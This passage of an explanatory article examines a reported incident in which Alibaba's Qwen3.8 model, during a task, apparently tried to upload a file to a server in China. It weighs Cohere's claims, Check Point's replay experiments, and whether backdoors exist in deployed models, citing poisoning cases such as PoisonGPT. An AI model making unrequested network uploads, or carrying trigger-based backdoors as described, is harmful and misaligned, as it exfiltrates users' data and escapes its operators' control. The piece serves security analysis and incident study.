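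Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen, so it has a commercial interest in the story, but it did not claim to have proved an attack. AsiaOne reports that Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, for instance from data about the computer systems Alibaba trained the model in. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by TechCrunch thought it was more likely left over from training. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, and that the model had more than three million downloads.

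Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, quotes Nick Frosst, one of Cohere's founders, as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". His statement goes further than the evidence, because the published incident concerns only one model.

The behaviour was also rare. Cohere saw it in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions, which could still mean up to 100 attempts a week in a service that handles ten million actions a week. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule, but a single repeat is weak evidence about an event this rare. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

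### Replaying the upload

Three days later, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), which tested the backdoor explanation by replaying the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026), a security analyst, describes the results in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Researchers gave the model the recorded session up to the point where the command needed a destination, then let it finish the command. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of which were invalid or looked like local network addresses.

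The 64 replays produced 52 different destinations, so no single destination can have appeared more than 13 times, or in about 20% of the replays. A fixed-target backdoor that sends data to one server should have produced that server's address nearly every time, since anything in the session that might have been a trigger was still there. The replay is therefore good evidence against that kind of backdoor, and fits better with a model that had learned what an upload command looks like and was making up the address.

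The replay doesn't rule out a backdoor whose target is uploading itself, whatever the address. The model had already started the command when each replay began, so the experiment couldn't show why the model started it or how often it would do so in a new session. In a second experiment, which began from a slightly earlier point, swapping the order of two tools in a routine check changed how often the model wrote a network command. Language models often react to small changes in wording, and this experiment also began after the model had decided to use a tool, so the result doesn't establish that there is a trigger that depends on order.

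Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor, and recommends restricting what the model may do until someone investigates further. That is sensible, because an unwanted upload can do harm whatever its cause. Showing that there is a backdoor would require finding a condition that reliably makes the model start uploads in new sessions, and nobody has reported one.

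### Whether such backdoors exist in deployed models

No sequence-triggered or target-switching backdoor is known in a deployed model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers of any kind "are not currently being seen in the wild", and the Qwen incident has not provided a confirmed example since. The model that CLIBE flagged is a suspected case of a varying trigger, which is a different design from sequence triggers and switching targets.

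The attacks that have occurred were simpler. People have uploaded models containing ordinary malicious code to public repositories. This code runs on the user's computer and needs no trigger in the model. Spammers have tried to change what Gmail's filter classifies as spam by feeding it misleading examples. A ByteDance intern allegedly sabotaged the company's model training by changing code. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers published a tampered language model under a name easily mistaken for a trusted one.

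These cases show that attackers can get at models and their training data, so lack of opportunity does not explain the lack of known backdoors. Attackers may have easier methods. Some backdoors may also have gone unnoticed, because the public scans used detectors developed mostly for triggers within a single input.
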